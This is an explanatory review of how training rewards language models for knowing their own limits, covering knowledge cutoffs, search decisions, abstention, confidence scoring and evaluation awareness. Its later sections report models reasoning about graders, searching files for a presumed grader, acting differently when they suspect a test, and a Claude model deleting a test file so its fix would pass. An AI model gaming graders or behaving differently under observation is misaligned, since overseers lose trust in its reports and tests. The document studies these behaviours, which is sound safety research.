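A model may also contain information about its cutoff that its answers don't reflect. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,342 facts that change over time, such as who leads a government or coaches a team. The models had up to nine billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. For each model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff.

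In pairs of one changed and one unchanged fact, the probe scored the changed fact higher 80% to 93% of the time. Methods based on the model's confidence were near chance, at 49% to 56%, because models often repeat an outdated answer with full confidence. The probe may partly be detecting which jobs often get new holders, but a formula based on how often each fact had changed in the past reached only 71%, compared with about 90% for the probe on the same questions.

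Elbadry and colleagues also gave pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions, about facts that had changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff almost always got the higher score. The researchers take this as evidence that the signal depends on what each model knows. However, each model had its own probe, trained on labels that already depended on its cutoff, so some of the difference may come from the labels.

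They conclude that the models store this information but don't use it when they answer. The evidence is indirect. Removing a direction in the network's activity changed few or no answers, but that direction was only related to the one the probe reads. If this conclusion is right, reinforcement learning could help most quickly here, because the models already have the information and reward would only have to strengthen its use, for example in deciding when to search.

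### One question under three conditions

Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama 2 who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. The model, whose knowledge ends in September 2022, named Tom Wolf, but Josh Shapiro had replaced him in January 2023. Whether training would reward a model for avoiding this mistake depends on the prompt and the grader.

Suppose a training set has questions about many such offices. The model can name who held each office at its cutoff, and each term ends soon afterwards. Half the questions are set before the handover and half after it. The model has no search tool, but its guess at the successor is right 60% of the time. A program gives a reward of 1 for the name in its answer key and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The table shows the average reward, with invented numbers.

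| Condition | Always names the old holder | Names the successor after the handover | Gain from using the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Date absent | 0.50 | Not possible | 0 |
| Date in the prompt, answer key from before the handover | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

When the prompt gives the date, training rewards using it. A model asked who governs Pennsylvania can compare that date with the end of the governor's term, so knowing its own cutoff adds nothing. The cutoff matters more for a job with no fixed term, such as coaching a football team, because the model can use it to work out how old its information is. Even then, if the model has no other name to offer, its best answer is the coach it remembers.

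When the date is absent, a model that knows its cutoff could reason that people use models for months or years after their cutoffs, so the handover has probably happened. If nine in ten questions came from after the handover, naming the successor would earn 0.54 on average and naming the old holder only 0.10. But a model could also learn by trial and error that naming successors scores better. Its cutoff stays the same throughout a training run, so this fixed habit can score as well as reasoning from the cutoff, and by the strict definition the reward gain is again zero. Such a model would act as though it knew its cutoff but might give the wrong month if asked for it.

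If the answer key is outdated, using the date lowers the model's reward, because correct answers about the present are marked wrong. A training set might contain both current and outdated keys. If a share s of the keys is outdated, then after the handover the successor's name earns 0.6(1 − s) on average and the old holder's name earns s. Using the date raises reward only while s is below 0.375. Above that, training favors acting as though the handover had never happened, which is the kind of false but useful belief that Betley describes.

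A model could do better still by working out when someone wrote the answer key. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows its answer will be graded in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Knowing its own cutoff doesn't help the model here. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of shortcut.

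Ordinary training may contain few questions where the cutoff matters. Developers write most tasks and answer keys before a model is finished, when little has changed since its data ended. More of the model's knowledge becomes outdated after release, when users run into wrong answers but usually no grader scores them. To reward a model for knowing its cutoff, developers would have to include questions whose answers changed after that date and give the model some way to find the new answers.

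## Knowing one's limits: when to use a tool and when to decline to answer

A model that can search the web can look up who governs Pennsylvania instead of remembering it, but to decide when to search, it needs some idea of what it already knows. When it has no way to find an answer, it has to choose between guessing and saying that it doesn't know. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expected training to reward this sort of self-knowledge. Later experiments suggest that whether it does depends mostly on the penalty for a wasted search or a wrong answer.

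### When a search is worth its cost

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and a search costs c. Let m be the model's chance of being right from memory and s its chance after searching. Searching earns s − c on average and answering from memory earns m, so the model should search when

s − c > m.

In an invented example, half the questions are easy, and the model gets 95% of them right with or without a search. The other half are hard, and it gets 20% right from memory and 80% after searching.

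| Average reward | Search is free | Search costs 0.1 | Search costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always searches | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.575 |
| Never searches | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Searches only on hard questions | 0.875 | 0.825 | 0.725 |
| Gain from knowing which are hard | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

When searches carry no penalty, a model that always searches does as well as one that searches selectively, so self-knowledge adds no reward. With a penalty of 0.1 per search, self-knowledge adds 0.05. The gain peaks at 0.15 when the penalty is 0.3, then shrinks to zero at 0.6, where searching is no longer worthwhile even on hard questions.

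Searching can also lower reward when the developer has set no penalty for it. If misleading pages lower the model's accuracy on easy questions from 95% to 90%, a model that always searches earns 0.85, while one that searches only when it needs to still earns 0.875. Knowing when to search then raises reward by 0.025.

### Training on correct answers alone

Search-R1 trains a language model to use a search engine and rewards it only for a correct final answer. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen et al., 2025) tested a seven-billion-parameter Search-R1 model on factual questions. The model searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% from memory.

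The F1 score for the decision to search combines two rates: how often memory was enough when the model skipped a search, and how often the model skipped a search when memory was enough. A model that never skips a search scores zero. But always searching is a sensible policy under Search-R1's reward, which doesn't penalize wasted searches. Search-R1 answered 39.4% of the questions correctly, against 27.6% for a model trained without a search engine.

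Training can also make a model search more than it needs to. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that a small model answered correctly early in training with zero, one or two tool calls. Late in training, the model made substantially more calls in all three groups. On some of the questions, noisy search results had turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

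This growth probably occurs because training strongly reinforces searching on hard questions, and the network learns a general tendency to search that carries over to easy ones. The model then becomes less selective about when to search, even as its average reward rises. The lack of a penalty for searching doesn't fully explain the growth, because if searching on easy questions didn't affect reward, training would neither encourage nor discourage it.

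### Penalties, labels and credit

The obvious remedy is to charge for searches. Lin and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.05 for each search, and compared it with Search-R1 and their own method, AdaSearch. These are the results for a model with three billion weights, averaged over seven question sets:

| Training method | Correct answers | Decision score (F1) | Memory was enough when it skipped a search |
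|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1 | Almost never skipped one |
| Penalty per search | 33.2% | 47.3 | 36.1% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0 | 45.1% |

Accuracy fell by about five points, even though a penalty of 0.05 should deter only searches that barely help. The penalized model had learned to search less, but it had not learned very well when a search was unnecessary. Memory was enough on 36% of the questions where it skipped a search, not far above the 23% of all questions that a model trained without search got right.

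AdaSearch separately trains the decision whether to search. In the first stage, the model practices answering the same questions from memory and with search, and only correct answers earn reward. The model then tries each training question several times from memory. If at least half of its attempts are right, AdaSearch labels the question as one the model can answer alone. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether it can answer a question alone and earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label. The finished model gives this verdict first, and the verdict determines whether it searches.

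This cut searches by 34% to 38% compared with Search-R1, but it is closer to teaching self-knowledge directly than to rewarding it on an ordinary task, because the training grades the model's judgment of its own knowledge, as in *KnowRL*. When Lin and colleagues used the same labels for supervised fine-tuning, the decision score was 51.1, not much lower than the 54.0 from reinforcement learning, so the labels seem to have mattered more than the training method.

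The decision score is also an imperfect measure of the search rule, because it counts a search as needed whenever the model can't answer from memory, even if the search would fail too. A model that loses reward for each search should skip searches that would fail.

Chen and colleagues avoid fixed labels, which go out of date as the model learns. At each step of training, their method (AKBE) has the model try every question both with tools and without them. It then picks an example for the model to imitate, alongside the usual reinforcement learning:

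| At least one correct attempt with tools | At least one correct attempt without tools | What the model imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The correct attempt with the fewest tool calls |
| Yes | Yes | A correct attempt without tools |
| No | Yes | A correct attempt without tools |
| No | No | Nothing |

Compared with ordinary training, this raised the accuracy of a model with four billion weights by an average of 1.85 points across seven question sets and reduced tool calls by 18%. More than a third of the average gain comes from one small question set, so the reduction in tool calls is the more reliable result. A rival method that penalizes tool calls reduced them further, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell from 45.4% to 41.3%.

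When the researchers took their examples from a fixed, fully trained checkpoint instead, the model made even fewer calls and lost about a point of accuracy on the same questions. They think those examples reflected knowledge the model didn't have yet. To know its limits during training, a model has to keep track of how they change.

But the method's test of what a model knows is too generous, because the model gets eight attempts without tools and needs only one correct answer to pass. In the invented example, the model gets a hard question right 20% of the time without tools, so it would pass the test on about 83% of such questions (1 − 0.8⁸). The method would often teach the model to rely on memory where a search would succeed four times as often. This may help explain why accuracy fell sharply when Chen and colleagues gave the imitated examples more weight.

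Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained a model to search more selectively without penalizing searches or grading its verdicts. Their method, CARL, gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, but divides the credit among the steps of an attempt. A critic, a small addition to the network, estimates the chance of a correct final answer before and after each step. If search results raise the estimate from 0.3 to 0.7, the search gets a credit of +0.4. A search for something the model could already answer correctly barely changes the estimate and gets almost no credit. Methods that give a whole attempt one score would reinforce that search along with the correct answer.

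CARL used a tool on 38.6% of the questions that a seven-billion-parameter model could answer from memory at least once in five tries, while Search-R1 used one on 82.6%. CARL also answered more of these questions correctly, 87.0% against 77.2%. When the model did need help, CARL used a tool 97.8% of the time.

This looks like the best evidence so far that a plain reward for correct answers can make a model act on its limits. The search rule suggests why it worked. Searches were free, so skipping them could raise reward only if they did some harm, and CARL's higher accuracy on questions the model already knew suggests that they did. (CARL also made better use of the searches it ran, which accounts for some of the difference.)

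Before the main training, however, Kumar and colleagues trained the critic on questions they had sorted by whether the base model could answer them. They gave their Search-R1 model the same preparation, so the comparison is fair, but neither model learned its limits from ordinary reward alone. Without this preparation, CARL scored about nine points lower on one of the main question sets.

### What models know about their limits already

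*Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models, with 8 billion to 235 billion weights, on difficult science questions. The models had not yet had any special training on when to search, and each could answer directly or first look for outside information. They chose to look for information 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they ended up getting wrong than on questions they got right.

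The models evidently had some sense of when they would fail, and ordinary reward could strengthen it, but it may not be knowledge about themselves. Some questions look hard to anyone, and a model that searched whenever it saw an obscure technical term would show the same gap. Researchers could test for self-knowledge by giving the same questions to models that know different things, as Elbadry and colleagues did with knowledge cutoffs. A model that knows its own limits should search on the questions it gets wrong and another model gets right.

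Ye and colleagues then trained models with a reward that resembles the search rule. For each question, they compare the accuracy of the attempts that searched with that of the attempts that didn't. If one group is more accurate by more than a set margin, its attempts become eligible for a bonus. Oddly, neither group gets a bonus when searching makes little difference, although a model penalized for each search would do better to answer directly in that case.

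The same training also rewarded good search queries and reusable notes, so the final scores don't isolate the effect of deciding whether to search. An eight-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 60.7%, but an ordinary search agent reached 57.7% after training.

A model can also judge correctly that it doesn't need a tool and use one anyway. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,076 tasks to compare models' judgments with their actions. Some tasks require tools, such as finding live data, some require none, such as translating or summarizing a text, and some mix the two. In one test, the model states which tools a task requires without doing the task. In the other, it does the task and the researchers record which tools it uses. For tasks that require no tools, a model's score is the share of tasks where it names none in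 the first test or uses none in the second.

| Tasks that require no tools | Completed correctly | Said it needed no tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 68% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 96% | 45% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Max | 96% | 13% | 19% |

GPT-5 classified 94% of these tasks as ones it could do without a tool, then used a tool on 41% of them. It had the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge didn't determine its behavior. All four models are well behind the current best, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

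Li and colleagues found that self-awareness correlates with success across the whole benchmark. On the tasks in the table it mostly doesn't, and models that used more tools tended to complete more tasks. If the tools made their work more reliable, using them was the right decision. The benchmark can't show whether it was, because it decides which tasks need no tools using a general rubric of what language models can't do, without testing each model. The language model that judged the results may also have favored attempts that used tools.

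### When it pays to decline

Now suppose that the model has no search tool. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs w. A model with a chance p of being right earns p − w(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer when

p > w/(1 + w).

If w is 0, answering raises the model's expected reward whenever it has any chance of being right. If w is 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if w is 9, only when it is more than 90% sure. The table applies these thresholds to the earlier example, where the model gets 95% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right from memory.

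| Cost of a wrong answer (w) | Always answers | Answers only easy questions | Always declines | Gain from knowing which are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.575 | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 9 | −3.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20 | −7.93 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing which questions are hard raises reward only when w, the penalty for a wrong answer, is between 0.25 and 19. With no penalty, a model that declines the hard questions loses the reward for the 20% it would have guessed right. If the penalty is 20, a model earns more on average by declining even the easy questions.

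Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that the first row holds in general. If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, declining is never a model's best response, whatever it believes about the answer key. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade this way. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

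The paper's remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This penalty comes from solving the answering rule for w. (For a target of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The paper's survey covers public tests, not the graders that companies use in training, but Olmo 3's mathematics checker also returned only 1 or 0. A search tool doesn't remove the problem, because guessing still scores better on average than declining when the search finds nothing useful.

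### Does reinforcement learning make models guess?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets that include questions a model should decline to answer, or answer only with caveats. Some of these questions lack a necessary detail, some rest on a false premise, and some concern events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. Both had learned to reason by imitating examples written by other models, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reward.

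Comparing Tülu 3's checkpoints is more informative. For most types of question, supervised fine-tuning and preference training made the model better at declining when it should, but the last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and checkable instructions, made it worse. This drop matches the answering rule with w at 0, and it happened in a model that had already learned to decline.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, report that standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which a model declines unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. When they made such problems 10% of the training data, the model largely continued to decline them and lost little accuracy on the answerable ones. Problems in ordinary training sets always have an answer, so a model trained only on them never earns reward for noticing that a problem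 has none.

Models that stop declining questions don't necessarily lose the ability to recognize which ones they can't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. In these cases, training seems to penalize acting on this knowledge but not having it.

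Changing the penalty changes the behavior, much as the rule predicts. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles with six different values of w:

- With no penalty, the model almost never declined, and about 15% of its answers were wrong.
- With a penalty of 1, it declined about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and fewer than 2% of its responses were wrong.
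- With a penalty of 20, it declined everything.

Early in training, the copy with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easier puzzles. Later it went back to answering nearly all of those, while it still declined more than 95% of the harder ones. A model that had merely learned to decline puzzles regardless of difficulty, or had lost the ability to solve them, would not have started answering the easier ones again.

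In a second experiment, on competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%. The model declined 34% of the problems, and its correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. For every 100 problems, it gave up roughly 26 correct answers to avoid 9 wrong ones, which implies that it would have gotten about 75% of the declined problems right. With a penalty of 10, answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than about 91% confident. Under this scoring, the cautious model averages about 0.35 points per problem and the original one about -0.25.

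Here too, the model may have learned which problems are hard in general. It also had to practice with the penalty, since stating one in the prompt isn't enough. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models of the time a prompt that stated the penalty for a wrong answer, and most declined less than 1% of questions even when the penalty was 100. A model trained with a different stated penalty on each task responded to the penalty, but only weakly.

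A penalty doesn't always work. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used an equivalent reward to train a model with 14 billion weights on trivia questions, in 12 runs with four variants of the method. None of the changes tested brought a consistent improvement. It worked better to leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate copy to predict whether its answers were right. This copy let through more answers than a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence (30.9% versus 20.2%), and fewer of them were wrong (14.5% versus 23.0%).

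The reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, so a longer one might have succeeded. The comparison with the selector is still useful because the selector learned from the same kind of right-or-wrong labels that the reward used. The network contained, or could learn, a fair amount about when its answers were wrong, but a penalty alone didn't make it use that information when deciding whether to answer. On a second set of questions, even the selector scored below a model that declines every question.

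### Rewarding honest confidence

A fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches a model to judge whether its chance of being correct is above or below a single threshold. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer sets that threshold at 50% for every question. It instead adjusts the reward for declining according to how often the model's other attempts succeed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that changing the threshold generally requires retraining the model, so it trains one model to follow whatever confidence target it is given.

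Another approach is to ask the model for its confidence and grade that too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), from the usual reward. A correct answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − (1 − 0.8)² = 0.96, and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.8² = −0.64.

If the model's real chance of being right is p and it states a confidence of k, its average reward is

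p − p(1 − k)² − (1 − p)k².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence k equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, and that maximum is p². The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly. It gains nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, since that earns 0.

The formula also gives the exact gain in reward from self-knowledge under this grader. A model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones does best by always stating its average accuracy, which earns the square of that average. A model that knows its chance p of answering each question correctly earns the average of p². The gain is the difference between the two, which equals the variance of p across the training questions. If p is 95% for half the questions and 20% for the other half, the gain is 0.375², or about 0.14. If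 every question were equally difficult for the model, the gain would be zero.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer. Like *KnowRL*, these methods reward self-knowledge directly, whereas ordinary grading rarely requires a model to state its confidence.

### Keeping track of a budget

Most training runs also cut off an agent's attempt if it goes on too long. In the logic puzzle experiment, the limit was 4,096 tokens. With a limit like this, an agent that wastes effort risks losing reward on nearly every task, even if the grader scores only the answer.

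Suppose a thorough method succeeds 90% of the time if the agent has room to finish it and never otherwise, while a quick method always fits and succeeds 60% of the time. If half the tasks leave enough room for the thorough method, always using it earns an average reward of 0.45, and always using the quick one earns 0.60. An agent that knows how much room it has and chooses accordingly earns 0.75, so the knowledge adds 0.15. If every task left the same amount of room, tracking it would add nothing.

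To pick correctly, the agent needs to know how many tokens it has left and how many the work will take. Developers can supply the first number. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds a running count of used and remaining tool calls to the prompt, to change the agent's behavior without extra training. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives the agent a token budget and updates the count after each step. Before the next step, the agent has to state how many tokens it will use and then keep to that number.

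The second number is a prediction about the agent's own future behavior, and a prompt can't supply it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make such predictions by stopping five leading agents partway through tasks in four environments and asking for upper and lower bounds on what the rest would take. Agents that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at predicting this, with a correlation of about 0.35. Five agents are too few for the exact figure to be reliable. But if training for skill had strongly rewarded these predictions, the most skilled agents should have been clearly better at them. The paper also found that agents can learn to make these predictions when trained to do so.

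## How awareness of tests and graders grew in real training runs

Training agents for skill seems to do little to improve how they budget tokens. But reasoning about tests and graders became much more common while OpenAI trained its model o3 on difficult tasks, before any safety training. Other developers' models have since shown similar increases. Reward could have strengthened this reasoning because it helps models do well on the tasks, but models may also have copied it from examples, and a habit can become more or less common by chance.

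### The o3 run

In a study for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints from one stretch of o3's reinforcement learning. They used alignment tests from Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI models. Each test simulates a situation where a model could lie, cheat or hold back.

The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% at the start of the run to 20.6% by the end. The training tasks included no alignment tests, so these remarks were neither rewarded nor penalized. If reward caused the increase, the habit must have carried over from other tasks.

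On OpenAI's own capability tests of hard engineering work, the model never wrote that it was in an alignment test, but metagaming, the broader category, also increased there. A model that considers which hidden tests might run on its code is metagaming even if it guesses wrong or has no view on whether it is in training, in a test or working for a user. The late checkpoint also acted on such thoughts, more often searching the files it could open for a grader it assumed was there.

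Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming well. In one test, where the model comes under pressure to falsify a log, the share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length. Cheating doesn't explain the increase well either, because successful cheating remained very rare across the training tasks.

Another test varied the model's incentives. In one version, the model is told that it is in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a possible reason to do badly. In a control version, scoring below the same threshold blocks deployment. Awareness of the test, by several definitions, rose significantly over training in the first version but not in the control, although the model is told in both that it is in an evaluation.

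If the model had only started talking more about tests, the increase would have appeared in both versions. The result suggests that the model considers oversight mainly when it is unclear which answer will serve it best. Betley's explanation that the model talks about graders as an excuse fits the result about as well, because a well-behaved model would need to justify doing badly on purpose.

### More use, but not clearly more knowledge

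A footnote in the study suggests that the model had not learned much about recognizing tests. When researchers showed it transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same stretch of training. OpenAI suggests that training changed how readily the model mentions testing, not how well it can tell tests from real use.

The share of attempts in which a model writes about being in a test is the product of two numbers:

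written share = share of tests it recognizes × share of those in which it writes so.

Suppose the model recognized 60% of the tests throughout training. To go from mentioning 2% of all tests to mentioning 20.6%, it would have to go from mentioning about 3% of the tests it recognized to about 34%. Reinforcement learning could produce this change by strengthening the model's use of a fact it already had, without teaching it anything new.

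That conclusion covers only the difference between tests and real use. A model could learn a lot about what graders check without getting better at recognizing tests. By the end of the run, the model was considering a wider range of things the grader might reward, though its guesses may not have been any better.

Some of the model's beliefs about its own training were probably false. In the log test, it sometimes wrote that it remembered losing reward for being honest on a similar task. The run had contained no alignment tasks, so the model is very unlikely to have learned this there.

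### Tasks with almost no such reasoning

Asked about everyday work, Schoen reported that the model also reasons at length about graders when its task is to fix the bugs in a codebase. It considers what hidden tests will check and how someone probably built the grader. Schoen also listed three kinds of task with almost no reasoning about oversight or feedback:

- very simple coding problems, such as those in the benchmark Mostly Basic Python Problems
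- tasks where a user explicitly permits an action that would otherwise look alarming, such as changing security settings
- single-turn chat questions about AI research, such as how to design a model that combines images, text and sound.

In the first two, the request makes clear what a good answer is, so the model gains little by thinking about the grader. The chat questions fit this explanation less well because they are vague, and a model could benefit from guessing what a rater would like.

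Schoen's rule of thumb, which fits all three, is to imagine a model trained only on capability tasks with rewards for outcomes, and ask when thinking about feedback would have helped it. Such a model has had little practice with raters' tastes in conversation, so it has no habit of considering them. The rule was an informal guess made after seeing the results, so its good fit is less impressive.

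The second kind of task had about 100 variants, and the model reasoned extensively about grading in only one of them, where the user asked for a realistic phishing email for a security training course. Such an email could do harm outside the course, so the model had two plausible ideas of what would score well. In the other variants, following instructions seemed clearly right.

These differences between tasks count against a simple form of the supply view. If the model had picked up a general habit of writing about graders from its examples, it should do so on easy coding problems too. But the examples may have contained such reasoning only for hard tasks. Outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not released o3's training data.

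### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. Olmo 3's public data and checkpoints let researchers track it across training stages. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Bharadwaj and Kirk found that written evaluation awareness was negligible in pretraining, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, fell with direct preference optimization and rose again with reinforcement learning.

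Each checkpoint received the same 444 prompts, eight times each. The prompts come from five safety benchmarks and contain material such as harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought mentioned that the prompt might be a test.

| Stage | Written awareness of testing | What the model trained on |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | About 1.2% by the end | General text and code |
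| Finished base model | About 15% | Extra stages, the last with long documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning | High, with a mild decline | Safety examples, 21% of which mention testing |
| Preference training | Much lower | Preferred answers (8% mention testing) and rejected ones (1.6%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Up by about half on average | The model's own attempts, which are not public |

The training data explain most of what happened in the early stages. After seeing the jump from 1.2% to 15%, a reader of the study ran the checkpoints in between and traced most of it to the stage with long documents. During fine-tuning, Olmo 3 imitated responses by DeepSeek-R1, which considered whether the prompt was a test in about one in five responses to a sample of 6,735 safety prompts. Olmo 3 could therefore learn to do the same without being rewarded for it.

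Preference training is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggested that awareness fell because the preferred answers mention testing less often than the fine-tuning examples did. But direct preference optimization compares the two answers in each pair, and the preferred ones mention testing more often than the rejected ones. Suppose that mentions in the two answers are independent, with a share a of the preferred answers and b of the rejected ones mentioning a test. Only pairs in which exactly one answer mentions it push the model either way, and the pairs that favor mentioning outnumber the others by

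a(1 − b) / b(1 − a) = (0.08 × 0.984) / (0.016 × 0.92) ≈ 5.3.

Under this simple account, preference training should have made Olmo 3 mention tests more, an objection that readers of the study also raised. But mentions fell, so something else about the preferred answers must have mattered more. The preferred answers came from a much larger model than the rejected ones and differ from them in many ways, so training could have reduced talk about tests as a side effect of teaching another style.

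### What more reinforcement learning did

The rise in the last stage is the most relevant to reward, because the model is no longer imitating text. Over ten checkpoints, awareness grew about 1.5-fold on average across the five benchmarks. It grew 2- to 2.5-fold on FORTRESS, whose prompts are the most realistic and elicit awareness least often.

Comparing Olmo 3 with its successor, Olmo 3.1, is close to an ideal way to separate the effect of reward from that of data. The two share the same base model, fine-tuning, preference data and reinforcement learning data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites Aranguri and Bloom's finding that this extra training roughly doubled written awareness. Under the supply view, the two models should differ little, apart from drift.

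Still, a single pair of models can't rule out drift. The five benchmarks aren't independent tests of it either, because their scores largely rise and fall together over training. The incentive view requires that attempts mentioning a test earned more reward than the others, but outsiders can't check this because the model's attempts during reinforcement learning are not public.

The judge also counted different kinds of thoughts as awareness. In some chains of thought, the model suggests that the user may be testing the AI's boundaries, which is a reasonable suspicion about a user trying to get around its safeguards. Such a remark is weaker evidence of how the model views its own situation than a remark about an evaluation by its developers would be. Olmo 3's training also differs considerably from that of leading models, so the order in which awareness rose and fell may differ in those models.

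Bharadwaj and Kirk also checked whether awareness was associated with different behavior. To avoid comparing easy prompts with hard ones, they looked at FORTRESS questions where some attempts mentioned a test and others didn't. The difference in refusals between the two groups of attempts tended to grow during reinforcement learning, but it varied a lot from checkpoint to checkpoint.

### Awareness from alignment training

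Alignment training can also increase this reasoning, as reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) contrasts the o3 run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose awareness Hobbhahn understood to have come mostly from alignment training. Anthropic identified internal features that became much more active during that training, and many of them concerned fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed some of these features, the model wrote less about being in a test and misbehaved more.

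Alignment training rewards good conduct in invented situations, so recognizing these situations as tests can help a model score well. Reward could therefore explain the awareness in Sonnet 4.5 too, but that reward would come from tasks that teach good conduct, so this would not show that fixing code or answering questions also rewards awareness of tests.

In another experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained a model not to scheme, and some of this training at least doubled its evaluation awareness. Awareness rose over a fairly small training run even though they had removed the examples that mentioned a test, so the model can't have copied its remarks about being tested from those examples. It could have learned to make such remarks earlier, and the remaining examples may still have contained behavior that makes the most sense in a test. Hobbhahn concludes that such awareness will emerge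 by default whenever developers train modern models with reinforcement learning, not only when a company chooses its tasks badly.

Hobbhahn also cites Claude Opus 4.5, which ended up with about as much written awareness as Sonnet 4.5 after a different training procedure. This is some evidence that the awareness wasn't caused by a fault in one procedure. But both models come from the same company, and the comparison doesn't separate alignment tasks from ordinary ones.

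### Grader awareness during Claude's training

Tests on finished checkpoints give only indirect evidence of what happens in training. Anthropic has also examined training episodes directly, looking at what its models write and at their internal activity. To interpret that activity, it uses a natural language autoencoder, part of which translates the activity at a given token into a short text description. These descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic doesn't treat them as a reliable record of a model's thoughts.

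Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two training episodes in which these descriptions mentioned a grader that the model never wrote about. In one, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, and the model deleted the file containing that test. The descriptions referred to grading at about 10% of tokens. The model's awareness of grading is unsurprising because the instructions had mentioned reward, but a monitor that read only the model's text would have found no sign of that awareness. Anthropic called the phenomenon rare and didn't test whether it affected the model's output.

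Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 estimates how often this happens. Researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across reinforcement learning and decoded the model's activity at 50 random tokens in each. In around 5% of episodes, the decoded activity referred to a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text did. In 0.5%, it suggested that the model was adapting its work to game the grader. The 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mention grading, so it is not a subset of the 5%.

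Anthropic acknowledges that the 5% could be too low. A sample of 50 tokens will almost certainly include such a reference if one token in ten in the episode carries one, but if only one in a hundred does, the sample will miss it in about 60% of episodes (0.99⁵⁰). Errors by the autoencoder or by the model that judged its descriptions could instead make the estimate too high.

Early in its training, Opus 4.8 also wrote about graders openly, mostly in tasks where it operated ordinary software through a screen. The instructions didn't mention training or grading, though the nearly empty computer and unusually detailed requests were some clues. When asked to add a post to a business's social media scheduler, the model listed what "the grader probably checks". In another task, it could write a query for a web analytics tool in two ways that would both work, and it asked itself whether the choice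 mattered to the grader.

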